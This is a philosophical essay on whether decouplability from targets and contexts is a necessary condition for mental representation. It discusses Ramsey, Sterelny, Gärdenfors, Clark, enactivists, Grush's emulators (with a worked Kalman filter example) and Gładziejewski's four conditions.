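# Decouplability as a criterion for mental representation, and whether context independence comes in degrees

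## What does it mean to say that an internal state is decoupled?

A mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, and that a person, animal or machine uses because it stands for that thing. Beliefs, memories and perceptions are familiar examples. Psychologists and neuroscientists have extended the idea to states that nobody is aware of having, such as patterns of firing in a rat's brain that stand for places in a maze. The idea has been central to the sciences of the mind since behaviourism declined in the 1950s, yet philosophers still disagree about what a state has to do to count as a representation.

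Decouplability is one popular criterion for mental representation. An internal state is coupled to a thing when an ongoing causal connection keeps the two in step, as when a weathervane turns with the current wind. The state is decouplable if it can still occur and perform its function when that connection is broken. For example, someone at the office can wonder whether the oven at home is still on and act on that thought. Todd Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, argues against making decoupling a requirement for representation and attributes the requirement to Brian Cantwell Smith, John Haugeland, Kim Sterelny, William Ramsey, Nico Orlandi and others. These philosophers do not all mean the same thing by decoupling, and part of the dispute is about what must be decoupled from what.

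### The thermostat and the job description challenge

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms, and at a certain bend it breaks a circuit and turns off the furnace. The bend covaries with the room's temperature, so we could call it a representation of that temperature. But someone who understands the metals and the circuit already knows why the furnace went off, and the label adds nothing to that explanation. The label can help explain why the strip is there. Fred Dretske, whose use of the example Ganson retells, pointed out that the designer chose the strip because its bend carries information about temperature. But that is a fact about the designer's choice, and the strip controls the furnace just by bending.

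Explaining what the strip lacks requires four terms: vehicle, content, target and context. Egan writes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that representations are physical, and so can cause things, and that they have content. The vehicle is the physical state or pattern that does the representing. Bechtel notes in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* that theorists commonly distinguish it from the content. A street map's vehicle is ink on paper, and its content is a certain layout of streets. The target is whatever the representation is supposed to be about on a given occasion. If a walker at dusk mistakes a fox by a hedge for a dog, the target is the fox and the content is "dog". The two do not match, so the walker misrepresents the animal. The context is everything else that surrounds the state, including the bad light, the hedge, the walker's expectations, and whatever else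 is going on in the walker's brain.

Representations differ from mere signs in that they can be wrong. Smoke in a forest means fire only in the sense that where there is smoke there is fire, so if there is no fire, the smoke never meant fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning, and contrasts it with the meaning of sentences and thoughts, which can be false. If someone holds a match under the thermostat's strip, the strip bends and the furnace shuts down in a freezing room. The strip may have misrepresented the temperature of the room, or it may have correctly reflected its own temperature, as it always has, and nothing about the strip itself settles which. The walker's case raises a similar puzzle, called the disjunction problem. If foxes in poor light set off the same state as dogs do, why take the content to be "dog",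 wrongly applied, and not "dog or fox", correctly applied?

In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) complained that philosophers had concentrated on puzzles of this kind, about where content comes from, and neglected the more pressing question of what a physical state must do to function as a representation at all. He called answering that question the job description challenge. In the first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, he uses a compass to separate the two questions. The needle's position depends by natural law on magnetic north, which explains how it carries information about north, but a person could understand that dependence perfectly without knowing that travellers use the needle to find their way. Similarly, a biologist who claims to have discovered a pump in some organ, but can only say that it absorbs a chemical, has actually discovered a sponge.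 Ramsey suspected that many theories in neuroscience and neural network research make the same kind of mistake, calling states representations when they don't function as representations.

An answer to the challenge can be too weak. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if the process takes X as input and then behaves in a way that depends on Y. Ramsey objected that digestion takes a cold beer as input and then behaves in a way that depends on what the drinker has already eaten, yet the beer does not designate that food. He called the result of such definitions pan-representationalism, on which representations turn up nearly everywhere and the claim that minds contain them stops being interesting. An answer can also fail to explain how a state represents anything without someone to interpret it. Road signs and maps work because somebody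 reads them, and a theory that puts a reader inside the head still has to explain how that reader understands what it reads.

Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls this a Goldilocks constraint, and adds that the standard must not be so high that it excludes states which scientists usefully treat as representations. She also finds a second constraint in Ramsey, that the answer should fit the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps, memories and hand signals. Robert Rupert, whom Ward cites, rejects this second constraint because he denies that a scientific notion has to answer to everyday usage. Ramsey had already answered this kind of objection by imagining a theorist who claims that "representations" cause most diseases, but who uses the word to mean viruses and bacteria. Viruses and bacteria do explain the diseases, but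 no notion of representation plays any part in the explanation. The reply seems to show that some link to the ordinary notion is necessary, but it doesn't show how close the link must be, and Ramsey conceded that applying his test takes judgement.

The strip is a detector, or receptor, meaning a state that some condition reliably triggers. Ramsey held that detectors as such are only relay switches in a causal chain. According to Ward, he compared them to the immune system, which responds reliably to infections without representing them. He was much more willing to count inner maps and models as representations, since their parts stand in for parts of the thing modelled. Decouplability offers a simple way to describe the difference. The strip is useful only while warmth is acting on it, whereas a street map is most useful when the street is out of sight.

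### What comes apart from what

According to Ward, there are "more notions of decouplability floating around than philosophers realize". She lists six in a table, but cautions that these are only a sample and that they need not compete, since different notions may suit different kinds of representation.

Writers on perception usually use "decoupling" to mean the separation of an internal state from the stimulus. In Ward's example, a state of mine represents a bagel only if it can occur when I am just imagining a bagel, with none in front of me, and also when the bagel is half hidden or the light is odd. Ward counts Tyler Burge and Nico Orlandi among these writers. In Orlandi's version, a representation both guides what its owner does and can occur without the thing it represents.

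Other writers decouple the action from the stimulus, so that the same stimulus can lead to different actions. For example, the same person may answer a ringing telephone one day, ignore it the next and leave the room the day after. Ward objects that this flexibility shows at most that the system has representations somewhere. It does not identify which states are representations, and a system that represents will also contain many states that do not represent anything. A close variant decouples the action from a state of the world instead of a stimulus. For example, milk can be sour whether or not anyone has smelt it, and the cook may pour it away or use it to make scones.

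Rick Grush's version of decoupling concerns a whole loop of control and feedback. For example, someone loading a car might stop, look away from the suitcases and work out the order in which they will fit. The controller, the part of the person that normally directs the lifting and turning, then gets its feedback from an inner model instead of the real suitcases. Grush calls such a model an emulator. It predicts how the body or the world will respond, and it can run without input from either.

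An internal state involved in action can be decoupled from behaviour, in that the same state can lead to different behaviours. A cook who intends to get a missing ingredient may go to the shop, a neighbour's house or the garden. Ward credits an early version of this idea to Ansgar Beckermann and builds her own account of states that direct action on it. Behaviour can also be decoupled from its function, in that the same movement can serve different purposes. I may raise an arm to greet a friend, and later make the same movement to keep the sun out of my eyes. On one reading of Carolyn Price, this variety of function justifies explaining the movement by a represented goal. Ward's counterexample is a bacterium that whips its tail sometimes to escape and sometimes to find food. If variety of function were enough, representations would be guiding the bacterium's movement however simple its internal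 workings were. She reasonably concludes that a test for internal representation must take those workings into account.

A state can have one kind of independence without having the others. Someone with a phobia of spiders might be able to picture a spider at any time but always respond to the picture with the same shudder. The image is then independent of the stimulus but tied to a single response. The cook's intention is not tied to any single response, but it hardly makes sense to ask whether it can occur without its stimulus, since an intention does not indicate anything in front of the cook. Calling a state "decoupled" is therefore incomplete without specifying what it is decoupled from, and the two best-known uses of the idea in work on animals specify different things.

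### Sterelny's decoupled representations

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) is an evolutionary history of belief, whose steps Spurrett (2015) sets out in *The Natural History of Desire*. The history begins with what Sterelny calls detection systems, which link one cue to one response. A cockroach, for example, runs when it feels a puff of air. Such a system needs few resources, but other species can exploit it. Some predators copy the flash pattern fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. Where single cues mislead in this way, selection can favour two improvements. Robust tracking combines several cues. Reed warblers, which cuckoos parasitise, judge a suspect egg by its size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Response breadth is the ability to respond in more than one way to what has been noticed, for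 example by fleeing from a predator, approaching it or simply staying alert.

For Sterelny, a decoupled representation is a state that tracks some aspect of the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Spurrett presents it as the product of both robust tracking and response breadth. David Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, takes response breadth alone to be the criterion, so that a state is decoupled to the extent that it prompts different behaviours on different occasions. Either way, the idea belongs with Ward's separations of stimulus or internal state from action, and it does not depend on whether the thing tracked is absent. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more watchful, and its recognition is decoupled in Sterelny's sense even if it occurs only when an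 eagle is overhead.

Papineau raises a difficulty that Sterelny mentions in a footnote. The monkey may have several more specific states, "eagle far away", "eagle in the middle distance" and "eagle imminent", each with one fixed response. Described this way, the monkey's states are no longer decoupled. Sterelny answers that at least the plain recognition of an eagle is not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but prefers to count a state as decoupled when it leads to different behaviour in combination with different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree shelters under it when hot and climbs it when hungry, and a finer description of the tree cannot explain this difference in behaviour.

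Experimenters can also apply Papineau's test, for example to a rat trained to press a lever for food when a bell rings. If the rat has learned only to link the bell with pressing, it will press whether or not it is hungry. If it has learned what pressing is good for, it will press only when hungry, and the same bell could come to prompt it to pull a chain when it is thirsty. The rat has a decoupled state by Papineau's standard only in the second case. Frogs probably do badly on this test, because separate visual pathways guide their prey-catching, their avoidance of obstacles and their escape from looming threats, and lesions can remove one ability and spare the others.

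### Gärdenfors's cued and detached representations

*Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition* (Gärdenfors, 1995) is mainly about representations of things that are absent. A cued representation stands for something in the animal's current situation, or is at least triggered by something in a recent one. A cat that hears crunching in a closet and expects a mouse has a cued representation of a mouse. A detached representation needs no such trigger. Gärdenfors's example is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips its leaves and comes back to fish for termites. No stick was visible as the chimpanzee walked away, and Gärdenfors thinks its behaviour can't be explained unless it had a representation of a stick and its use. Because the example is an observation and not an experiment, it illustrates the concept better than it proves the claim about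 chimpanzees.

Cued representations can be sophisticated. Gärdenfors illustrates this with Sverre Sjölander's comparison of a snake and a cat. The snake strikes at a mouse by sight or by sensing its heat, follows the bitten mouse by smell, and finds its head by touch before swallowing it. Even if the mouse drops dead in full view, the snake follows the smell trail to reach it. The cat combines information from sight, hearing, smell and touch. It expects a mouse that goes behind a curtain to come out the other side, and it will wait at a hole where a mouse has disappeared. The cat's state therefore doesn't depend on any one sense or any one view of the mouse, but it is still cued, because a mouse triggered it a moment ago.

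This is why Ganson says that a representation can be decoupled without being detached. He calls a state decoupled if it can help produce behaviour without depending on any specific stimulus condition, and detached if it works "off-line". The cat's state is decoupled but not detached.

*Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* (Brinck and Gärdenfors 1999) further divides detached representations into those that depend on a referent and those that don't. A rat's map of a maze is detached because the rat can represent the food when far from it, but the map depends on a referent because it requires a real maze that the rat has explored. A chimpanzee's representation of a stick is independent of any referent, since the animal may never find a suitable twig. Human fantasies about things that never existed are even clearer cases of independence. Gärdenfors had already said in 1995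 that there is no sharp line between cued and detached representations, and that detachment has both degrees and types.

### Now or possibly, absent or varied, target or context

A state can be decoupled now or merely able to be. When I look at my keys on the table, the keys are acting on my eyes and my state is coupled to them. When I later recall in the street where they are, my state is decoupled from them. The criterion requires only the ability to be decoupled, since otherwise nobody would represent anything while looking at it, which is absurd. Brinck and Gärdenfors therefore count a representation of something present as detached if it could have been active had the thing not been there. Ward makes a similar claim about states that direct action, which need only be able to bring about their results in other ways, even if they never have to. Recording a state only while its target is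 in view does not test whether it meets the criterion.

The bagel example also did not distinguish the case where the bagel is gone from the case where it is still there but the light or angle changes. A state might persist through every change of light and angle yet never occur without a bagel. Burge's work on perceptual constancy, such as seeing an object as the same size while it comes closer, concerns this tolerance of variation and does not require absence. As Ward notes, whether a state tolerates variation depends on how finely one counts stimuli. If a bagel seen from one millimetre further away is a different stimulus, even the earliest stages of vision respond alike to different stimuli and so count as decoupled. One can reply that which differences matter depends on the explanatory purpose, or on the parts of the system that use the state, but neither reply yet gives a clear rule.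 Absence is easier to apply, because whether there is a bagel in the room does not depend on how anyone counts stimuli.

The last distinction is between independence of the target and independence of the context. Brinck and Gärdenfors treat "detached" and "context-independent" as synonyms, taking the context to be the animal's current situation. But a state can be independent of its target and still depend on its context. Suppose I am standing in a dark street during a power cut and I remember that the shop is to my left. I cannot see or hear the shop, and nothing that happens to it now would alter my state, but I turn left and arrive. If I had turned round before setting off and still thought "the shop is to my left", I would have gone the wrong way. Whether the thought is correct depends partly on where I am and which way I face, and these facts belong to the context rather than the target.

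Conversely, many people recognise a face wherever they meet it, on a beach or in an office, yet cannot call it to mind when its owner is away. The state that occurs on meeting Anna has the same content, "Anna", and the same uses in all those places, so it is fairly independent of context. But if it occurs only when Anna's presence triggers it, it is not at all independent of its target.

A state that depends less on context is not necessarily better. I could store the fact that the shop is on the north side of the square, and that thought would still hold however much I turned round. But to get to the shop, I would also have to know where I was and which way was north. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of a dental appointment. Knowing that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist's at noon on the first of April is no use unless you also know that you are Liz Taylor and that today is the first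 of April. A rat with a map of the maze likewise has to represent where on the map it is. Brinck and Gärdenfors conclude that a creature with only detached representations could not act on them.

### A working criterion

The requirement can now take a form that is definite enough to test:

**A state R represents a target T for a system only if R can occur and guide the system appropriately while T is not acting on it.**

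"Only if" makes this a necessary condition, and meeting it does not by itself make a state a representation. When someone presses the button in a stairwell, a timer keeps the light on for two minutes, which is useful to the person climbing the stairs after the button has been released. The timer's state meets the condition, but one may still deny that it represents anyone.

The word "appropriately" matters because a state can easily occur without its target. The match flame bent the strip while the room was cold, and the furnace shut down. The criterion requires that the system can do well without the target, as I do when I reach the shop in the dark. The criterion risks being circular if "appropriately" just means "as befits something that represents T". We can avoid this by taking the standard from the task and asking whether the person arrived, whether the cat got the mouse, and whether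 they would have done worse if R had been different.

"Acting" has to include acting through the signs that ordinarily indicate the target, or the test becomes too easy to pass. A barometer falls before the storm arrives, but nobody would call it decoupled just because the storm is still out at sea. The snake on its smell trail is not decoupled either, because the trail acts on it at every step. The cat at a silent, scentless hole passes because no such sign is acting on it, although Gärdenfors would class its state as cued. The criterion is therefore weaker than his notion of detachment, since it permits any amount of past contact with the target, including contact a moment ago.

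The criterion is useful for states about how some concrete thing is, was or will be, but not for intentions or thoughts about numbers. An intention aims at something that does not exist yet. Because that thing cannot act on anyone, the intention would meet the criterion trivially, so Ward looks for another kind of decoupling in such cases. The same goes for thoughts about numbers.

It also assumes that R is the same state on both occasions, which may be false in the case of perception. When I see the shop and later remember it, the same type of state may occur both times, first with the shop in view and then without it. Or seeing may involve one state and remembering another, which seeing helped to produce. In that case the memory passes the test, but the visual state fails it because it never occurs without something in front of the eyes.

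## Why should a representation have to be decouplable?

One argument for decouplability starts from what representations are for. John Haugeland gives a version of it in "Representational Genera" (1991), where he sets out what makes a system representational. A plant whose leaves follow the sun is not a representational system, because the sunlight itself turns the leaves. Shores (2013), in *Andy Clark. 8.2 of Being There*, contrasts the plant with a solar panel that follows a table of predicted solar positions and never detects the sun. The stored coordinates guide the panel as sunlight guides the plant. Smith draws a similar contrast using an imaginary "super-sunflower".

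### Standing in for what is missing

Haugeland gave three conditions for a representational system, which Facchin quotes in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*:

1. The system coordinates its behaviour with something that is not reliably present to it.
2. It does so by having something else stand in for the missing thing and guide behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general representational scheme, so that the system has related stand-ins for a range of situations.

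The third condition excludes cases like the stomach, which secretes juices at the sight of food. The juices arguably stand in for a meal that hasn't arrived yet, but they don't belong to any wider scheme. Facchin objects that this condition is circular, since it uses the word "representational" to explain what representation is. The wording is circular, but we could probably repair it by requiring that different inner states correspond systematically to different situations, as the panel's coordinates correspond to different positions of the sun.

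The first two conditions suggest an argument for decouplability:

1. A representation stands in for what it represents.
2. A state can stand in for something only if it can guide behaviour without a signal from that thing.
3. So a representation must be able to guide behaviour without a signal from what it represents.

Premise 2 has some appeal, since an understudy who could go on stage only alongside the lead actor would not be standing in for anyone. But Andy Clark, whose discussion Shores summarises, thought Haugeland's conditions too restrictive. Some neurons in a rat's brain fire according to which way its head is pointing, as part of a systematic code. Clark wondered whether these neurons could function without continuous signals from the rat's body. Even if they couldn't, he wanted to count them as representations, because otherwise we would miss what information the brain is using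 and where.

Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, later distinguished two meanings of "stand in". In the weak sense, an inner state stands in for something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses it to control behaviour. In the strong sense, the state must also be able to control behaviour appropriately when the thing is absent or doesn't exist. The rat's neurons would qualify in the weak sense even if they stopped firing as soon as the bodily signals ended. Clark called strong stand-ins the clearest cases of representation, but didn't say they were the only ones.

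The argument depends on this ambiguity. Premise 2 is true only in the strong sense, but someone who counts the rat's neurons as representations will accept premise 1 only in the weak sense. To persuade that person, a defender of decouplability needs another reason to deny that weak stand-ins are representations.

### Can a coupled state be wrong?

The possibility of error might supply that reason. Error matters to the explanatory use of representations as well as to their definition. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that misrepresentation explains failure, much as correct representation explains success. For example, part of the reason people with delusions struggle in life is that they get the world badly wrong. The argument from error is short:

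1. Any representation can be wrong.
2. A state that occurs only when its target is present cannot be wrong.
3. So any representation can occur when its target is not present.

A state's target can differ from its content. The walker at dusk took a fox for a dog while the fox was in plain view and acting on the walker's eyes, so the error did not require the target to be absent. Premise 2 looks obvious if we think instead of a state with the content "dog" that occurs only when there is a dog.

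Quantities show even more clearly that error requires the possibility of a mismatch between a representation and its target, but not the target's absence. A car's fuel gauge with a sticking float may read half full when the tank is nearly empty. The gauge is wrong about how much petrol is in the tank, though there is some the whole time. Similarly, a room always has some temperature, so a state that represents the room's temperature never occurs in the absence of its target, yet it could be wrong every day.

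The argument does establish the weaker conclusion that the connection between a representation and its target must be loose enough to let them disagree. If the fuel level alone fixed the needle's position, the needle could never be wrong. But decouplability requires more than this, since a state could go wrong in many ways when its connection is broken and never guide the system appropriately.

### What does a stand-in explain?

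Another argument for decouplability concerns explanation. Since sunlight already accounts for the turning of a leaf, an inner "representation of the sun" would add nothing to the account. The same seems to go for any system whose target is always there to drive it:

1. A state represents something only if its doing so helps to explain what the system does.
2. If the thing is always there to cause the behaviour, its own influence explains what the system does, and a representation of it would explain nothing more.
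3. So a state represents something only if the system can sometimes act without that thing's influence.

The argument owes much of its appeal to Clark and Toribio's *Doing without representing?* (1994). Roboticists such as Rodney Brooks had built machines that moved around by responding directly to their surroundings, and other theorists had offered the steam-engine governor as a model of cognition without representation. Some concluded that the sciences of the mind could do without representations altogether. Clark and Toribio accepted that these systems did not need representations, but objected that the systems' problems were not "representation-hungry", because a usable signal from the relevant thing was always available to drive the behaviour.

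Clark and Toribio described two kinds of representation-hungry problem. The first involves reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. For example, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female can often count on her support in a fight. Other macaques that have seen the grooming tend to avoid fighting the groomer, even long after the grooming is over. Nothing in front of them seems to explain their caution, so they have presumably stored something about who groomed whom.

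The second kind involves responding to things that have no physical signature in common. Facchin's example is the pope's belongings. A ring, a robe and a staff look nothing alike, and none gives off a signal that marks it as the pope's. Clark and Toribio thought that a system able to treat such things alike would have to group very different inputs into one category, and would then need an inner state that corresponded to that category.

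This second kind of problem counts against premise 2. The pope's ring may be reflecting light into someone's eyes, and we might still need to explain how they class it with the robe and the staff. So if Clark and Toribio are right about the second kind, a representation can be needed to explain what someone does while its target is present. Rings and robes can both produce the person's state, so one might call it decoupled from any particular stimulus. But this shows only that the state tolerates variation in the stimulus, and the argument was supposed to show that the target's influence must be able to stop.

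Clark also gave a more historical defence of the link with absence. He argued that a major reason for believing in inner representations at all was to explain how people can plan next year's holiday or count the windows of a house they used to live in. In his account, theorists only later extended the idea, perhaps problematically, to states that merely carry information. Clark may be right about where the idea came from, but it doesn't follow that the extension was a mistake. He himself thought that using the label in this weaker sense helps us understand what a group of neurons is for.

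### The enactivist reply

Enactivists hold that cognition is largely an organism's active engagement with its surroundings. Radical enactivists, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, add that basic forms of this engagement involve no content. Thoughts about absent things are an obvious difficulty for them, because nobody can engage with a house that no longer stands. Facchin notes that this difficulty has several names, and that Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld, for example, discuss it as the challenge of "higher" cognition.

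Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that an object's absence makes the crucial difference. They imagine a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to get through her hallway. After the sideboard is removed, she still walks the same curve in the dark or when she is distracted. Her abilities did not change when the sideboard was removed, so if she got around it without representing it before, she is not representing it now.

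Degenaar and Myin treat mental imagery in the same way. On some theories, seeing is a kind of exploration, in which a person moves their eyes and head and the light changes in characteristic ways. Imagining something then partly involves repeating this routine without the thing. Some evidence supports this: people who picture an object make the eye movements they would make if they were looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Degenaar and Myin argue that if seeing involves no representations, re-enacting it need not involve any either. They also discuss responses to things with no common signature, pointing out that a small piece of iron will move if someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. The movement does not represent any of these causes, even though they are very different and have the same effect.

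The iron example shows that convergence is not enough for representation. The sideboard example is less convincing as a model of thought about absent things, because the woman's curve no longer does her any good. Such a model needs to explain why people are so often right about things that are not in front of them. Suppose that she correctly counts the windows of her childhood home with her eyes shut. She would have given a different number for a house with more or fewer windows, so some process inside her must preserve something about how the windows were arranged. That process might be a sequence of suppressed eye movements, but the sequence gives the right answer only because it matches the house, and she cannot check it against the house while she counts. Many representationalists would say that such a sequence is what they mean by an inner stand-in.

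Hutto and Myin would answer that a reliable correlation between an inner state and the world is not enough to give the state content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they say that "there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction", meaning some way the world has to be for the state to be correct, and they don't think correlation provides such conditions. Piccinini, in *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a blog post on the book, suspects that the dispute is only about words. Cognitive scientists call certain inner states representations, Hutto and Myin would rather they didn't, and Piccinini asks whether "schmepresentations" would be acceptable. He adds that Hutto and Myin do allow content in thought that involves language, and so owe an account of content themselves. Hutto replies under the post that content is a substantive commitment of cognitive science, and that finding cognition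 without it would change the field.

The dispute is probably partly verbal, but there is also a substantive disagreement about the woman who miscounts the windows. A representationalist will say that her inner state was wrong about the house and that this explains her wrong answer. A radical enactivist can say that only the spoken answer was wrong, and that the inner process merely failed to produce a good one.

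The enactivist reply bears only indirectly on decouplability. Degenaar and Myin deny that dealing with absent things is *sufficient* to show that someone has representations, but decouplability is meant only as a *necessary* condition, so the requirement could still be true even if they are right. They do challenge the idea that the boundary between representing and not representing falls between absence and presence. But their argument can also be reversed, because if the same process occurs in seeing the windows and in imagining them, someone who is sure that imagining involves representation can conclude that seeing does too.

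### Do people need the stand-in to be inside?

Facchin, by contrast, reads Clark and Toribio as claiming only that nobody had yet explained thinking about absent things without appealing to representations, not that such thinking *must* involve them. But he thinks they assumed that when a target is absent, the information needed to deal with it is usually absent from the surroundings too. He asks us to imagine Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 kilometres from the centre of Milan, and wants to see the city's cathedral. She has never been to Milan and has no mental map of the route, but she gets there by following signs, reading the metro map and perhaps asking people.

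Facchin is right that Benedetta doesn't need an inner stand-in for the cathedral's location. She can follow the signs much as the snake follows the scent trail to its mouse. But something still has to explain why she keeps heading for the cathedral, and why she follows the airport's signs to the trains rather than those to the toilets. Facchin replies that he is only trying to show that the information is available, not to explain how her mind works. He also admits that dreaming strongly resists a non-representational treatment, but sets it aside as exceptional. However, counting the windows of a former home with one's eyes shut gets just as little help from the surroundings, and it is a fairly ordinary thing to do.

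In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) reported that he now found his old argument less compelling. He thought it had conflated two properties. Reasoning is *disengaged* when the thing it is about is absent, and *decontextualised* when it goes on without close perceptual contact with anything nearby. Suppose I am planning a barn door and lay a small stick on my sketch to show where a strut will go. My reasoning is disengaged because the door doesn't exist yet, but it is far from decontextualised, because I am looking at the sketch and moving the stick around. Clark's distinction is close to the one between independence of the target and independence of the context, and my planning has the first without much of the second.

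The barn door example also shows why success with an absent target is weak evidence for a decoupled state in the head. The stick is standing in for the strut, and my visual state may be tightly coupled to the stick. To support the claim that people have inner stand-ins, we need an example of something inside them that can stand in for an absent target without help from an external object like the stick.

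### Emulators

Grush's inner models, or emulators, are a promising candidate. They normally run alongside the thing they model and improve on the information from the senses (Grush 2002, *An introduction to the main principles of emulation*), but offline they can produce imagery or help choose between actions. Clark and Grush (1999) argued that such models are a good place to look for representation in creatures built for action.

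Clark explains the idea with the example of reaching for something. The brain guides the arm partly by signals from the arm about its own position, which take between 200 and 500 milliseconds to arrive and have an effect. Yet within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach, people make corrections that seem to depend on such signals. Engineers face the same problem in chemical plants, and one common solution is to add a circuit that predicts the feedback from the plant's last known state and the latest command. The controller can then use the prediction instead of waiting. Clark cites evidence that a circuit involving the cerebellum does something similar for the arm, using a copy of the motor command.

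When real feedback does arrive, the emulator can combine it with the prediction. Grush uses an engineering method called a Kalman filter, whose central step in a simple case is:

**new estimate = prediction + gain × (sensed value − predicted value)**

The prediction comes from the last estimate and the motor command. The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the sensed value counts. In a Kalman filter, the gain depends on how reliable the prediction and the sensor are. If the prediction has an error variance of 9 and the sensor has an error variance of 1, the gain is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, so the estimate mostly follows the sensor.

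Suppose that a hand is at the 10-centimetre mark on a table and the brain issues three commands, each of which would normally move it 4 centimetres. The table is sticky, so the hand actually moves only 3 centimetres each time, and the sensor reports its position correctly. After the first command the prediction is 14 and the sensed value is 13. With a gain of 0.9, the new estimate is 14 + 0.9 × (13 − 14), which is 13.1. The next prediction starts from that estimate, and so on:

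| After command | Sensed position (cm) | Estimate, gain 0.9 | Estimate, gain 0.5 | Estimate, gain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13.10 | 13.50 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 16.11 | 16.75 | 18 |
| 3 | 19 | 19.11 | 19.88 | 22 |

At a gain of 0.9, the estimate stays within about a millimetre of the hand. At a gain of 1, it would copy the sensor reading, whatever the prediction was. At a gain of 0, it is based on the prediction alone, and its error grows by a centimetre with every command. The estimate would go 14, 18, 22 even if the hand could not move.

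Zero gain impairs real reaching, but imagery requires it. When I imagine sliding my hand across the table, my hand stays at 10 and the sensor keeps reporting 10. At a gain of 0.9, the first imagined movement would take the estimate only to 10.4, and the sensor readings would keep pulling it back toward 10. At zero gain, copies of the motor commands can drive the emulator through the whole movement while the muscles do nothing. The estimate is then decoupled from the hand, although it still depends on the commands.

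It is less clear whether an emulator is decoupled if it only fills in for late feedback. Feedback signals take at least 200 milliseconds to have an effect, so 70 milliseconds into a reach, the latest usable signal describes the arm as it was at least 130 milliseconds before the reach began. If the target is the arm's current position, the emulator's estimate guides the correction before that position has had any effect on the estimate. The estimate therefore seems to meet the criterion.

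But the thermostat's strip also takes time to warm up, and we don't want to call it decoupled from the room's present temperature just because it always lags slightly. The strip's bend matches the room's temperature a moment ago, whereas a good emulator's estimate matches the arm's current position, because the emulator uses the motor command to estimate that position before the signal arrives. The strip does nothing comparable. Still, if we take the target to be the arm itself, as its position changes over time, then the arm never stops acting on the emulator, because its delayed signals keep correcting the estimate. An emulator that worked only under these conditions would never be decoupled from the arm, only from the arm's present position for a fraction of a second at a time.

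Offline use is therefore the better evidence of decoupling, and Clark acknowledges that the claim that the same circuit serves both purposes is a conjecture. In support of it, he notes that mental rehearsal can improve people's sporting skills and that the cerebellum, usually regarded as a motor area, is active during mental imagery. We would expect both findings if imagery used the emulator for reaching. But activity in the same region does not establish that the same states occur there during both reaching and imagery.

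### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Even if emulators are decouplable, one can ask how much their status as representations depends on it. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, treats decouplability as one of four conditions a mechanism must meet to represent something. He illustrates them with a toy car that drives itself round an S-shaped track. Inside the car is an S-shaped groove. As the car moves forward, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the steering wheel to match.

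1. **Structural resemblance.** The relations among the parts of the vehicle match at least some of the relations among the parts of the target, and the mechanism's success depends on this match. The groove works because it has the shape of the track.
2. **Guidance of action.** Some other part of the mechanism uses the vehicle to adjust to conditions it has no direct contact with. In the car this is the steering wheel, which never touches the track.
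3. **Decouplability.** The vehicle can guide action while it has no causal connection to the target.
4. **Detection of error.** The mechanism can register that the vehicle is wrong. The simple car can't, but one with sensors on its sides could stop after a certain number of bumps and select another groove.

Gładziejewski distinguishes weak from strong decouplability, which is a different distinction from Clark's between weak and strong stand-ins. The groove is *weakly* decouplable because the track acts on neither the groove nor the steering wheel, even though the track is right under the car. A representation is *strongly* decouplable if it can do its job while the target has no causal connection to the system as a whole. As an example, Gładziejewski imagines a more elaborate car that contains a miniature of itself and a miniature track, and tries out different grooves before it sets off.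 Planning a journey before leaving home also requires strong decouplability. Gładziejewski requires only the weak kind for representation. The argument from standing in seems to be able to support only that requirement, since the groove already steers the car in place of any signal from the track.

He thinks that Grush's emulators satisfy all four conditions. They mimic the body's behaviour, guide movement, run offline, and compare predicted with actual feedback. That comparison is the term in brackets in the update equation. The last two conditions apply at different times, because an emulator running offline has no feedback from the imagined movement to compare with its prediction. Any mistake therefore goes undetected until the person actually moves.

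Gładziejewski goes beyond the first two conditions because they seem to let in a key. A key opens a lock only if their shapes correspond, but nobody thinks that the key represents the lock. Decouplability excludes the key because the key works only when it is in the lock. Detection of error would usually exclude it too, since an ordinary lock has no part that registers a failed turn. Decouplability makes a clearer difference in the case of a hotel door that flashes red when a guest tries the wrong card. The card meets the other three conditions, since its code has to match the code in the door, its code controls the bolt, and the door registers a failure. Yet the card still doesn't seem to represent the door, and of the four conditions only decouplability explains why.

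Elsewhere the conditions overlap. Gładziejewski defines the part that uses a representation as one that is not causally coupled to the target, so the second condition already includes half of weak decouplability. And a mechanism that detects errors by prediction has to produce its prediction before the real signal arrives. Gładziejewski counts a model that does this as at least weakly decouplable, so the third condition adds little or nothing for such mechanisms.

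Decouplability matters most for a mechanism that is steadily coupled and has some cruder way of detecting failure. Suppose we replace the car's groove with a flexible channel. Two feelers run along the walls of the track just ahead of the wheels and bend the channel into the shape of the next stretch. When the feelers lift, the channel springs straight. The rudder follows the channel, the steering wheel follows the rudder, and sensors on the sides of the car count the bumps. The channel has to resemble the track, it guides the steering, and the car can register when a stuck feeler has bent the channel into the wrong shape. But the channel is useful only while the track is acting on it.

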